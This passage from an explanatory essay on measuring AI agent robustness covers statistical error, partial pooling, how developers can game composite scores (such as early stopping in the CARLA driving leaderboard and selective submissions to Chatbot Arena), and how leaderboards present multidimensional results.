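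Confidence intervals don't account for bias in the choice of tasks. Toolathlon has 79 tasks, and Xu and colleagues report on the 25 for which the clean run and all twelve perturbed versions finished within their computing budget. This set may leave out tasks that take agents a long time, which may also be the tasks that perturbations disrupt most.

### What repeated runs can and can't fix

Running each task several times reduces the luck in individual attempts, but it adds no new tasks. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of error. For M tasks with N runs each,

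variance of the success rate = (V_between + V_within / N) / M

V_between measures how much the agent's chance of success differs from task to task, and V_within measures the average random variation between runs of the same task. Running each task more times shrinks only the V_within term.

In the example with 25 tasks and 20% success, the two terms add up to 0.16 when N is 1. Suppose 0.10 of this comes from differences between tasks. Running each task five times would reduce the standard error from 8 points to 6.7, while running 125 different tasks once each would reduce it to 3.6. Testers who treated the 125 repeated runs as separate tasks would also report 3.6, understating the error by almost half.

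Repeated runs are more useful for measuring a drop, because pairing already removes much of the difference between tasks. They are also enough for anyone who cares only about these 25 tasks. Milletarì and Kundu point out that with enough attempts, testers can measure an agent's average on a fixed set of tasks as precisely as they like.

Adding more tasks does not remove all the uncertainty. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) examined how leaderboards are affected by the scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. On a scale where 1 is perfectly reliable, rankings of fixed combinations of model and scaffold scored at least 0.93. Rankings of models alone scored between 0.15 and 0.84, and an unlimited supply of similar tasks would have raised those figures by at most 0.10. Xu and colleagues ran all ten models in one scaffold, so a row of low scores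 in their results could be due to the model or to the way that scaffold presents the perturbation.

### Partial pooling

A tester who can't afford more runs can still get better estimates by letting small cells borrow information from the rest of the table. This is called partial pooling. It moves each result x towards the overall mean m, and moves noisy results further:

estimate = m + (τ² / (τ² + SE²)) × (x − m)

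Here τ is the spread of the true effects, which testers estimate by taking the observed spread and subtracting the spread that chance would produce. When the true effects hardly differ, τ is small and every cell's estimate ends up near the mean. A cell with hundreds of tasks has a small SE, so its estimate barely moves.

For the four tool edits, the version of this method in Herlihy and colleagues gives a mean drop of 10.7 points and a τ of about 4.4, assuming again that no gains offset the losses. The 19 rewritten descriptions have a standard error of about 7.0 points, so their result keeps 28% of its distance from the mean:

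10.7 + 0.28 × (21.1 − 10.7) = 13.6 points

The estimate for fake tools rises from 4.3 points to 8.6, and the gap between the two edits shrinks from 17 points to 5. The estimate for changed lists of actions, which is based on only six cases, falls from 16.7 points to 11.4. An estimate of τ from four groups is very rough, but 5 points is probably a better guess at the true gap than 17.

On the hospital data, Herlihy and colleagues found that three methods of this kind were much more accurate than separate estimates, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. One of the three, their own structured regression, includes an effect for each attribute and one for each full combination. It penalises large effects, so the estimate for a combination differs from what its attributes predict only when the data support the difference. This avoids the flaw that the purely additive model showed on Toolathlon.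 The regression gave only a modest gain in certainty, with intervals at most 20% narrower than the ordinary ones.

*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) gives a simulated example with two models and three sets of questions, one of them small. A bootstrap interval for the difference between the models ran from −5.9 to +1.0 points. Because the interval included zero, it missed a real difference. Partial pooling reduced the influence of the small set. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) uses partial pooling within a family of perturbations. It treats prompt templates as the units to pool and estimates from a small number of trials how much performance varies among them.

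Pooling pulls extreme results toward the average, whether they are real or due to chance. If false descriptions truly lower scores by 21 points, an estimate of 13.6 understates a serious weakness. The formula assumes that the families are broadly alike, and the weak correlations between some of them give reason to doubt that. Testers can check by fitting the results with and without pooling and comparing how well each version predicts data left out of the fit. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work, used this method to choose a model that pooled results across its five tasks. Printing the raw result and its interval beside the pooled estimate shows readers how far pooling has moved each cell.

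## What happens when developers optimise for the composite

Confidence intervals and partial pooling guard against chance errors, but not against developers who know the scoring formula and adjust their agents to raise the score. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) gives the better-known version: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

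With a composite robustness score, this can happen in four ways:

- Developers work on whichever heavily weighted family is cheapest to improve.
- They find behaviour that the formula rewards but users don't want.
- They train the agent on the perturbations in the test, or on close relatives of them.
- They run many tests and publish only the best results.

A team that tries ten changes and keeps the one with the highest score may do several of these things without meaning to.

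### Improving the cheapest family

Agent A from the first example succeeds on 76% of tasks in three families and 44% under tool faults. If its developers have time for only one project, they could raise the three strong families to 80% or raise tool faults to 54%. With equal weights, the first project adds 3 points to the composite and the second adds 2.5, so a team optimising for the composite picks the first. For the travel company, where half of the disturbed tasks are tool faults, the first adds 2 points to the success rate on those disturbed tasks and the second adds 5. The first project is better for the firm with steady tools, so optimising for the composite does harm only where the weights don't match the user's needs.

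In that example the neglected family stays as it was, but it can also get worse. The clearest measurements come from image recognition. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, tested models on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small pictures damaged in 15 ways. They compared standard training with three alternatives. Noise training adds random noise to the training images. Adversarial training adds small changes calculated to fool the model. AutoAugment applies a varied mixture of image transformations. These are some of the accuracies, in percent, averaged over five levels of severity:

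| Images | Standard | Noise training | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 96.9 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 | 78.3 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 76.2 |
| Motion blur | 80.8 | 77.2 | 80.5 | 84.9 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 94.6 |
| Changed contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 95.3 |
| Average of all 15 types | 77.3 | 82.9 | 81.0 | 86.1 |

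Noise training raised average accuracy by 5.6 points, and the three kinds of noise in the test accounted for 5.0 of those points. Accuracy also improved on three of the five blurs, but it fell on six of the 15 corruption types, including a drop of 25 points under changed contrast. Yin and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which adversarial training cut accuracy on the most severe contrast change from 85.66% to 55.29%. Both methods look like improvements if only the average is reported, but adversarial training worsened the mean corruption error, which penalises new mistakes on easy types more heavily.

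Yin and colleagues explain the pattern by frequency. Any image is a sum of patterns, from broad, gradual changes in brightness (low frequency) to fine detail that varies from one pixel to the next (high frequency). Natural images are mostly low-frequency. Random noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, so it obscures the fine detail first. Many blurs also remove that detail. A model trained on noisy images therefore learns to ignore fine detail and rely on the broad patterns. Fog and contrast changes mainly alter those broad patterns, and the model is now less able to compensate by using fine detail.

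To test this, they added noise of a fixed strength, limited to certain frequencies. When the noise was limited to the lowest frequencies, the standard model made less than half as many errors as the noise-trained and adversarially trained models. With high-frequency noise, those two did far better than the standard model.

Frequency alone doesn't explain the results, though. If it did, training on noise with the same frequency profile as fog should protect against fog, but it lowered accuracy on the thickest fog from 74% to 46%. Yin and colleagues suspect that models become insensitive to fine detail more easily than to broad patterns, because broad patterns carry much more of the information in natural images.

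AutoAugment improved results on 14 of the 15 types, even without its brightness and contrast changes, which were removed because they appear in the test. So a method can improve robustness to noise without reducing robustness to contrast changes, but a developer who watches only the average has no reason to check. Similar trade-offs can occur in agents. The fine-tuned model in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, for instance, improved on multi-turn tasks but got worse at recognising irrelevant functions. Requiring a minimum score for every family would penalise such a loss.

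### Exploiting the formula

A formula can also reward behaviour that nobody wants. The best-documented case comes from CARLA, a driving simulator with a public leaderboard. Its score combines progress and safety rather than results from several perturbation families, but the formula is simple enough to show exactly how it can be exploited. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), who entered the competition themselves, explained the exploit in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*.

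In version 2.0 of the leaderboard,

driving score = route completion × infraction score

Route completion is the percentage of the route that the car drives. The infraction score starts at 1, and each infraction multiplies it by a penalty factor, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian or 0.6 for hitting another vehicle.

Let L be the length of the route in kilometres, x the fraction that the car drives, and I the infraction coefficient, which is the average penalty factor per kilometre. If infractions occur at a steady rate, the infraction score after xL kilometres is I^(xL), and the driving score is

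DS(x) = 100 × x × I^(xL)

Driving further raises x but shrinks I^(xL). The derivative shows which effect is larger:

DS′(x) = 100 × I^(xL) × (1 + xL ln I)

This derivative is zero at x = −1 / (L ln I), and the score falls after that. The peak comes before the end of the route if x < 1 at that point, which means I < e^(−1/L). For an average route of 10.295 km, the threshold is 0.907. An agent whose only infractions are collisions with other vehicles falls below this threshold at about two collisions per route.

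The stopping distance that maximises the score is −1/ln I kilometres, which doesn't depend on the length of the route. Zimmerlin and colleagues estimated I at 0.43 for their own model, so its best stopping point is after 1.18 km, or 11.5% of the way. The formula predicts a score of about 4.2 for stopping there and about 0.02 for driving the whole route.

Real infractions don't arrive at a steady rate, so they tried it. On 20 long validation routes, they compared ordinary runs with runs in which the car stopped after one kilometre:

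| Training data | Stops early | Route completion | Infraction score | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All towns | No | 68.5% | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| All towns | Yes | 11.5% | 0.43 | 5.10 |
| Test town left out | No | 50.2% | 0.10 | 1.08 |
| Test town left out | Yes | 10.9% | 0.34 | 3.73 |

Stopping early multiplied the score by about five in one case and three and a half in the other, without improving the driving. In the 2024 competition, Zimmerlin and colleagues had their car stop after 1.5 km and finished first in one track and second in the other. They point out that no leading entry completed more than 18.1% of its routes, and infer that all of them stopped early, whether on purpose or not. Some of those cars may have got stuck, which the completion figures can't rule out.

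They propose replacing I^(xL) with I, so that the penalty depends on infractions per kilometre instead of the total. The score becomes 100 × x × I, which always rises with distance. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) adopted this version for long routes in *PlanT 2.0*.

The organisers chose a different repair. CARLA announced that participants had learned to look for the best moment to stop rather than try to finish, and introduced version 2.1 in March 2025. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* gives the new penalty:

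P = 1 / (1 + sum of coefficient × number of infractions)

The coefficient is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for another vehicle, 0.6 for a static object and 0.4 for running a red light. If these weighted infractions build up at a steady rate of c per kilometre, the score is 100x / (1 + cxL). Its derivative, 100 / (1 + cxL)², is always positive, so driving on always pays. For a car that hits one other vehicle per kilometre on a 10.3 km route, the two versions compare as follows:

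| Distance driven | Score under 2.0 | Score under 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 5.8 | 5.7 |
| 2 km | 7.0 | 8.1 |
| 5 km | 3.8 | 10.8 |
| Whole route | 0.5 | 12.2 |

The new formula still leaves some reason to stop when the danger lies in one place. A car that has driven 80% of its route without an infraction has 80 points. Finishing safely would give it 100, but finishing with one vehicle collision would give it 59. Stopping therefore gives a higher expected score if the chance of that collision is above 49%. This incentive is much less perverse than the old one, since a cautious driver might also stop. The change did nothing about the collisions themselves. In *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets*, Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues (2026) ran the model of Zimmerlin and colleagues on CARLA's long routes and found that collisions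 still made up most infractions.

Retention ratios have a similar loophole. Suppose an agent completes 80 of 100 clean tasks. Sixty of those 80 are sturdy, and it still completes 57 of them under perturbation. The other 20 are fragile, and it completes only 4. Its retention ratio is 61/80, or 0.76. If its developers make it refuse the fragile tasks, the ratio rises to 57/60, or 0.95, although the agent now completes fewer tasks both with and without perturbations. The absolute drop also shrinks, from 19 points to 3. Success under perturbation falls from 61% to 57%, so refusing would not improve the agent's rank on a leaderboard that uses that figure.

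### Training on the known perturbations

Developers can also raise a score by teaching an agent to handle the test's own perturbations. Keeping those perturbations out of training is the usual precaution, but Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) showed in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that it isn't enough. They trained image models on several kinds of transformation, none of which was motion blur, and tested them on motion-blurred images. Models trained on geometric changes still did much better than a standard model, because overlaying shifted copies of a picture produces something like a blur. Models trained on colour changes did no better than the standard model.

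They then measured how close each training method came to each type of damage in the test. Their measure uses only the closest training transformation, because a model can learn from rare examples. When they mixed impulse noise and motion blur in training, error on impulse noise stayed low until the mixture contained almost no impulse noise. Across 512 combinations of transformations, closeness predicted error well for 12 of the 15 types of damage, with rank correlations above 0.6.

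If closeness explains the gains, they should shrink on damage that looks different. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new types and kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, adjusted so that a standard model found the new set about as hard as the old one. They fixed the selection method before looking at how the training methods performed. The table gives error rates in percent, and the last column is the share of each method's improvement over standard training that survived:

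| Training method | ImageNet-C | New types | Improvement that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1 | 57.7 | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 65% |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 60% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 58% |
| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 | 41% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 13% |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian scored almost the same on ImageNet-C. On the new corruption types, AugMix kept more than half of its advantage, while Patch Gaussian, which trains on patches of noise, kept about an eighth. Five robust models that didn't depend mainly on such training showed no consistent decline, so the new types weren't simply harder.

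Despite these results, progress on a known test can still be useful. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) found that improvements on ImageNet-C carried over to real blurry photographs. Mintun and colleagues suggest that improvements carry over when the new damage resembles the old, which would explain both findings. They therefore recommend that researchers, who have only fifteen types in ImageNet-C to develop against, keep a separate test set of perturbation types, as they already do with images.

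*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent agent competition that used hidden tasks in this way. Teams built agents for industrial maintenance tasks, such as diagnosing faults in chillers. They could change how the agent planned its work in the planning track, and how it carried out a fixed plan in the execution track. During development, teams saw their scores on 11 public scenarios. The organisers then ran each team's best public entry on 11 hidden scenarios about other kinds of equipment.

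In the execution track, public and hidden scores had a correlation of −0.13, which is weak evidence for Patel and colleagues' conclusion that public scores carried no signal about hidden performance. The figure comes from 13 teams' best entries, not from the 234 submissions that finished, and the data are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.65 to 0.5. The scores were also coarse, with only five different public scores across the 13 teams. The public leader's fall from 72.73% to 45.45% was a drop from 8 to 5 scenarios out of 11. The average score fell by only 1.4 points, which is hard to reconcile with widespread overfitting.

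The planning track gives better evidence. Public scores predicted hidden ones to some extent, with a correlation of 0.69 over 20 teams, but the average fell by 11.3 points from public to hidden. Some of that drop is expected from picking each team's best public result, and some may come from the unfamiliar equipment. The public scores had also stopped distinguishing between entries. An entry equivalent to the starter template scored 72.73%, the same as one with a prompt twelve times as long.

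The competition's composite gave the public scenarios a weight of 60% and the hidden ones 30%, which rewarded work on the public scenarios. The overall winner scored 45.45% on the hidden scenarios in both tracks, while the fourth-placed team scored 54.55% in planning and 63.64% in execution. The last 10% went to a measure of semantic match, which had almost no effect because the organisers left it on a scale from 0 to 1 while the other scores ran from 0 to 100. When Patel and colleagues tested 80 combinations of the semantic match scale and the weight of the execution track, the official winner stayed first in only 44% of them.

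For perturbation tests, the risk grows as developers start to train agents for robustness. *AgentRobustBench* comes with a training recipe that exposes agents to randomised perturbations. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) describes another, which inserts unexpected tool responses into successful runs and trains the agent to recover, rewrites tool names and descriptions, and adds impossible tasks that the agent should refuse. Its training perturbations come from a generator that has no access to the specific variations in the test. This keeps out exact copies, but the rewritten tool names and impossible tasks are meant to fix weaknesses that the paper's own test had found. An agent trained on reworded tool names will probably do well on any test that rewords tool names, but its score is little evidence of how it would handle a different problem, such as a tool that returns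 a wrong price.

Rewording is especially easy to train for, because a language model can produce paraphrases in any quantity. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) uses paraphrased questions to check whether benchmark scores are inflated, but warns that a developer could train on paraphrases and pass the check. It advises treating its published test questions as used.

### Choosing which results to publish

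Publishing a table instead of a composite removes the incentive to raise one particular average, but it gives developers more results to choose from. According to *GardenBench* (2026), companies releasing new models usually report the benchmarks that suit them and omit weaker results. They could do the same with the rows of a robustness table.

Chance makes the selection more misleading. Suppose an agent is equally good in all twelve families, each row has a standard error of 8 points, and the errors have a correlation of 0.4, as in the earlier example. A developer who quotes only the best row will then overstate the agent's true success rate by about 10 points on average.

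With a fixed composite, developers can't choose which rows to report, but they can still choose which version of the agent to submit. Singh and colleagues found that some companies had a lot of room to do this on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers and each model gets a single rating. These companies could test several versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google, but none from academic laboratories.

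To measure the advantage, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The 17-point gap between the identical copies is well within the margin of error of about 20 points on each rating, but publishing only the higher score would still raise the model's rank. If those margins are 95% intervals, a company that tested 27 identical copies and published the best would gain about 21 points on average.

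Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, but the experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on their motives. Choosing the best of several versions is a normal part of development, but the published rating is misleading because it includes the luck that helped that version win. A fresh round of votes on the chosen version would remove most of that luck from the rating.

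Private tests also give developers data to train on. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned models on different data mixtures of the same size. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but had limited benefit on other tasks.

The rows of a table may also describe different models. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. A robustness table assembled that way could show strong results in every perturbation family when no single agent has them, and a composite calculated from its rows would be just as false.

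On balance, a complete table from an independent tester is harder to game by selection than a composite score. If everyone knows that the test has twelve families, a missing row is easy to notice, but a weak family isn't visible in an average. When developers can publish whatever they like, a fixed composite is harder to game, because they at least have to count their worst family. Neither form protects against choosing among versions, and independence isn't a complete safeguard either. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) points out that a benchmark's designers may pick examples that favour certain kinds of model, deliberately or not.

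Singh and colleagues recommend that leaderboards publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and limit each company to a few versions at a time, such as three. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), a review of how companies report tests for chemical and biological risks, proposes that developers state in advance what evidence would signal a substantial rise in risk. An agent's developer could likewise name the perturbation families, severities and number of runs before testing.

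Outsiders can also check how much of a published lead could come from selection. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) assumes that a company privately tested a given number of versions and calculates whether picking the best could explain its lead. If it could, the lead is too small to rule out hidden testing, though this doesn't prove that any took place.

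Even a table with every row present depends on choices that readers can't see. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) re-examined their own perturbation tests of two models on five safety benchmarks. They found that software details could produce a conclusion without showing up in the reported numbers. After they applied six checks, none of their results still counted as confirmed. Two models are too few to show how common the problem is, but a developer may be able to improve a row by changing a setting, without hiding anything.

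## How readers and leaderboards use results with many dimensions

A detailed table helps only readers who reach the relevant row. Leaderboard designers decide which figures appear first, which column determines the order and which results require another click. Journalists, companies and other websites then repeat only some of the figures. Researchers can easily document what leaderboards display and what others copy, but they know much less about how either affects readers' decisions.

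### What leaderboards show first

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes results on the metrics that Rabanser and colleagues developed. Its front page ranks 15 agents by overall reliability. Accuracy (the clean success rate) and overall reliability come first in each row, followed by consistency, predictability, robustness and safety with their component scores. These are some of the columns for five of the agents, with retention ratios in the last three:

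| Rank | Accuracy | Overall reliability | Tool faults | Changed format | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.6% | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 79.0% | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 80.0% | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 7 | 50.3% | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 15 | 16.7% | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

The third agent is more accurate than the first and does at least as well in all three perturbation families. It ranks lower because the first agent leads by 0.05 on consistency and 0.03 on predictability. A buyer who cares mainly about perturbations should prefer the third agent. The table has all the figures that show this, but a reader who looks only at the ranking will choose the first.

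Sorting by a robustness column would be no more reliable. Sorting by rewording would put the seventh agent first, although that agent completes only half of its clean tasks. Sorting by tool faults would leave eight agents tied for first, including the one that completes 16.7% of its clean tasks.

The safety columns don't affect the ranking. The second agent ranks above the third, although the third scores higher both on how often it follows the rules (0.99 against 0.94) and on how little harm its violations do (0.88 against 0.47).

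The front page also has just one row per agent, covering both GAIA and τ-bench. Readers have to open other pages to see the benchmarks separately or to rank agents by robustness alone.

Princeton University's *HAL*, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, comes from the same research group and emphasizes accuracy. Its front page lists the three most accurate agents on each of nine benchmarks, with the cost of each run beside the score. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, two agents tie at 9.2%, but the one listed first cost $111.11 to run and the one below it cost $1.74.

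The full tables are one click further on. Princeton University's *GAIA Benchmark*, in a version that predates Claude Sonnet 4.5, splits accuracy into three levels of difficulty:

| Rank | Model | Overall | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 (hardest) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Opus 4 High | 64.85% | 71.70% | 67.44% | 42.31% | $665.89 |
| 2 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet High | 64.24% | 67.92% | 63.95% | 57.69% | $122.49 |

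The overall gap is one question out of 165. On the hardest level, the second model answered four more of the 26 questions correctly, and its run cost less than a fifth as much. A four-question lead from a single run is weak evidence that the second model is better at hard tasks, but the one-question gap is even weaker evidence for the overall ranking. The table marks both runs as Pareto optimal, meaning no other run was both cheaper and at least as accurate.

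HAL has stopped adding new models while the group works on reliability. Its tables have no robustness column, and the tracker's main table has no cost column, so a buyer who wants to compare agents on both robustness and cost has to match them across two sites.

General rankings of models usually condense results further. Epoch AI's *Models* lists 390 models and gives a release date, an index score and a rank for each of those at the top. In September 2026, three models with the same rounded score of 162 ranked fourth, fifth and sixth. LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview*, from the operators of Chatbot Arena, instead ranked its two leading text models joint first in October 2025, with ratings of 1451 and 1446. Sharing a rank discourages readers from making too much of a small gap, without taking up extra space.

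### HELM's change of headline

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) has used two different headline figures for HELM, its family of language model leaderboards. *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) ranked models by one of them, mean win rate, which is the share of other models that a model beats on each test, averaged over all the tests.

They chose the win rate because the tests used different measures of success. An average of unlike measures is hard to interpret, but a win means the same thing on any scale. They acknowledged as a drawback that a model's win rate depends on which other models are in the table.

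A small invented example shows how much this can matter. Models X and Y take five tests, and then a third model, Z, joins them:

| Test | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 80 | 60 |
| 2 | 80 | 70 | 50 |
| 3 | 70 | 60 | 40 |
| 4 | 50 | 54 | 52 |
| 5 | 60 | 64 | 62 |
| Mean score | 70.0 | 65.6 | 52.8 |
| Mean win rate before Z joins | 0.60 | 0.40 | – |
| Mean win rate after Z joins | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

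Before Z joins, X leads by winning three of the five tests. Z then finishes last on those three tests, so Y beats one of its two rivals on each and earns half a win. On the other two tests, Z finishes between Y and X, so Y beats both rivals and X beats neither. Y now leads by 3.5 wins to 3, although neither X's nor Y's answers have changed. X still has the higher mean score, because adding Z does not affect the mean of either.

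The more recent leaderboards use the mean score. *HELM Long Context* (Stanford CRFM, 2025), which tests models on very long inputs, and *HELM Arabic* (Stanford CRFM, 2025) compare models this way. With a mean score, adding a model doesn't change the order of those already in the table, and readers can partly interpret one model's score without seeing the others. The old objection to averaging unlike measures still applies, though, and both headline scores let a strong result on one measure offset a weak result on another.

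The model that leads a leaderboard overall may not be the best at a particular task. GPT-4 led HELM Lite overall, but Yi-34B was best at answering questions about stories and Llama 2 70B was best at answering search queries from memory.

HELM Lite also dropped a set of perturbation tests, which altered the original HELM's questions to measure robustness and fairness. Liang and colleagues left them out because the results, at least on HELM's simple measures, correlated well with ordinary accuracy.

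That is a reasonable way to save money, but it can discard useful information. In *AgentPerturb*, the clean and perturbed scores of the ten models on Toolathlon correlate at 0.97, even though some models lost a far larger share of their clean success than others. Strong models mostly stay ahead of weak ones under perturbation, which is enough to keep the correlation high.

### What survives when others repeat a result

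Results can lose detail when other people copy them, even in good faith. On HAL, an agent called HF Open Deep Research, running on GPT-5, scored 62.80% on GAIA. The full table also gives its scores on the easiest questions (73.6%) and the hardest (38.5%). Princeton University's *HF Open Deep Research* reports that the run cost $359.83 and that it is not on the cost-accuracy frontier. Wizwand's *Assistant Tasks on GAIA (official)*, a third-party ranking, lists the same agent and model at 62.8 but omits the scores by difficulty and the cost, so readers can't see that other agents did better for less money.

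Steel.dev also repeats a single GAIA score for each system, but it warns that the top entries combine several models and that their scores usually can't be credited to any one model.

Readers can easily lose track of which system a score belongs to. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of research papers by running the code. With Princeton University's CORE-Agent software, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 42.2%, behind the older Claude Opus 4.1 at 51.1%. HAL's front page gives Opus 4.5 a score of 77.8% with Claude Code, and 95.5% after people corrected grading errors by hand. Someone who quotes one of the Opus 4.5 scores without naming the software or mentioning the grading corrections could report that the model fails most of the tasks or that it has solved the benchmark.

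Copies also outlive corrections. A summary of the Princeton study on daily.dev reports that agents scored between 30% and 75% for consistency on repeated tasks. The Princeton group later found a mistake in its formula, which had given a score of zero to every task where an agent's runs did not all end the same way. The corrected score for a task is

consistency = (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five now scores 0.36 on that task instead of zero. In the tracker's current table, consistency of outcomes runs from 55% to 87%. The group also added new models and closed several routes by which agents could reach GAIA's answers, so the formula accounts for only part of the change. But it can only have raised the scores, and readers of the summary still see the lower ones.

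A bug in HELM Arabic left out the background passages for some questions in two of its seven benchmarks. Stanford CRFM corrected the leaderboard, but the original announcement still shows the old figures, with a note explaining the error. Anyone who copied a mean score from the announcement before June 2026 would not have seen that note.

News coverage and policy documents tend to keep the conclusion and leave out the numbers. The headline of Kahn's (2026) Fortune article on the Princeton study, *AI agents are getting more capable, but reliability is lagging*, summarizes the trend fairly but doesn't help readers choose an agent. Princeton University's *RFC AI Agent Security*, the research group's own reply to a request for information, lists weaknesses in each dimension, including that agents "break under minor input variations". In the tracker, retention under rewording ranges from 0.76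 to 0.96. The phrase describes agents at the bottom of that range much better than those at the top, and readers of the reply can't tell which agents are which.

Model announcements often compare a new model with its rivals on one figure per benchmark. Upstage's model page, *Solar Open 2 250B*, lists the new model at 86.3 on the science test GPQA-Diamond and DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 88.9. This comparison is useful to people who want a model to answer science questions. GPQA was not designed to measure robustness to perturbation, so the comparison does not show that DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost almost half of its APEX-Agents score under perturbation.

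### A single index in a paper that argues for detail

Researchers who argue for detailed results also use summary scores for things outside their main subject. Xu and colleagues recommend reporting robustness by the source of the disturbance, along with the cost of recovery and whether agents notice problems. But when they examine whether more capable models are more robust, they measure capability with a single number, the Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

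They use the firm's highest published score for each model family, at maximum reasoning effort where the firm tested several settings. Their own records don't include the effort setting for every model, so they couldn't always match the index score to the version they had run.

They found that more capable models tended to lose less, but the trend was weak and not statistically significant with ten models. The published figures give rank correlations of about 0.3 on APEX-Agents and 0.4 on Toolathlon. Some pairs of models with similar index scores differed greatly on APEX-Agents:

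| Model | Index score | Relative degradation on APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 60 | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 58 | 43.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52 | 46.6% |

The choice of index score could weaken the trend. If a model ran at a lower effort setting than the one used for its index score, the mismatch adds error to the measure of capability, and random error usually pulls a correlation towards zero. The DeepSeek comparison avoids this problem because Xu and colleagues ran both models at maximum effort, the same setting as in the index.

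The three models with the highest index scores lost an average of 8% of their clean score on APEX-Agents, compared with 27% for the other seven. Someone who had to pick a model without any perturbation results would have done well to start with those three. But the index would have been a poor way to choose between the two DeepSeek models, and Xu and colleagues advise measuring robustness directly in the setting where the agent will work.

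### What practitioners do with benchmark scores

In *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States in September 2024 about how they use benchmarks at work. They found participants through professional contacts, social media and recommendations from other participants. Eight participants worked in research, eight on products and three in policy, and 16 were men. The interviews covered AI benchmarks in general rather than perturbation tests of agents.

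All 19 participants used benchmarks to compare models with one another. Low scores influenced their decisions more than high ones, because a poor result could stop work on a model, while a good result was rarely enough to decide the question. One research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" to a project.

What people did after a good result depended on their job. In academic research, beating the previous best score could be enough, and one participant said a paper that failed to do so wouldn't be published. People in products and policy wanted to know whether a model was good enough for a particular use, which a comparison with other models can't establish. Many of them built their own tests or had people try the model. A software developer said he had never seen anyone decide whether to launch a product because of a benchmark. His account conflicts somewhat with the finding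 that low scores can block deployment, but with so few participants, the difference may only reflect different workplaces.

A research scientist working on products described colleagues asking "why did numbers get worse on this dimension?" and then finding a mistake or undoing a change. If they had seen only a drop in a single overall score, they would have known that something was wrong but not where to look.

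If practitioners mostly use scores to rule models out, a separate result for each perturbation family should be more useful to them than an average. Agent A from the first example might pass a first check with its overall score of 68, but its 44% under tool faults might rule it out for the travel company. The advantage of separate results is an inference from the interviews, since nobody showed participants the same results in both formats. Hardy and colleagues recommend that benchmarks account for trade-offs "rather than relying on a single score", but they didn't test whether doing so leads to better decisions.

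Leaderboard designers make stronger claims about readers with less evidence. HAL's front page states that developers "can't tell the difference from 1D leaderboards" between agents with similar accuracy and very different costs. That is true of any table that omits cost, but developers can look up prices or run their own trials, so they may not choose wrongly in practice. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) presents charts of accuracy against cost as a way to help practitioners choose agents under real constraints. Rabanser and colleagues assume that a single metric is not enough to understand how an agent behaves. Whether buyers read the extra columns and choose better because of them is a separate question.

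### Evidence from food labels

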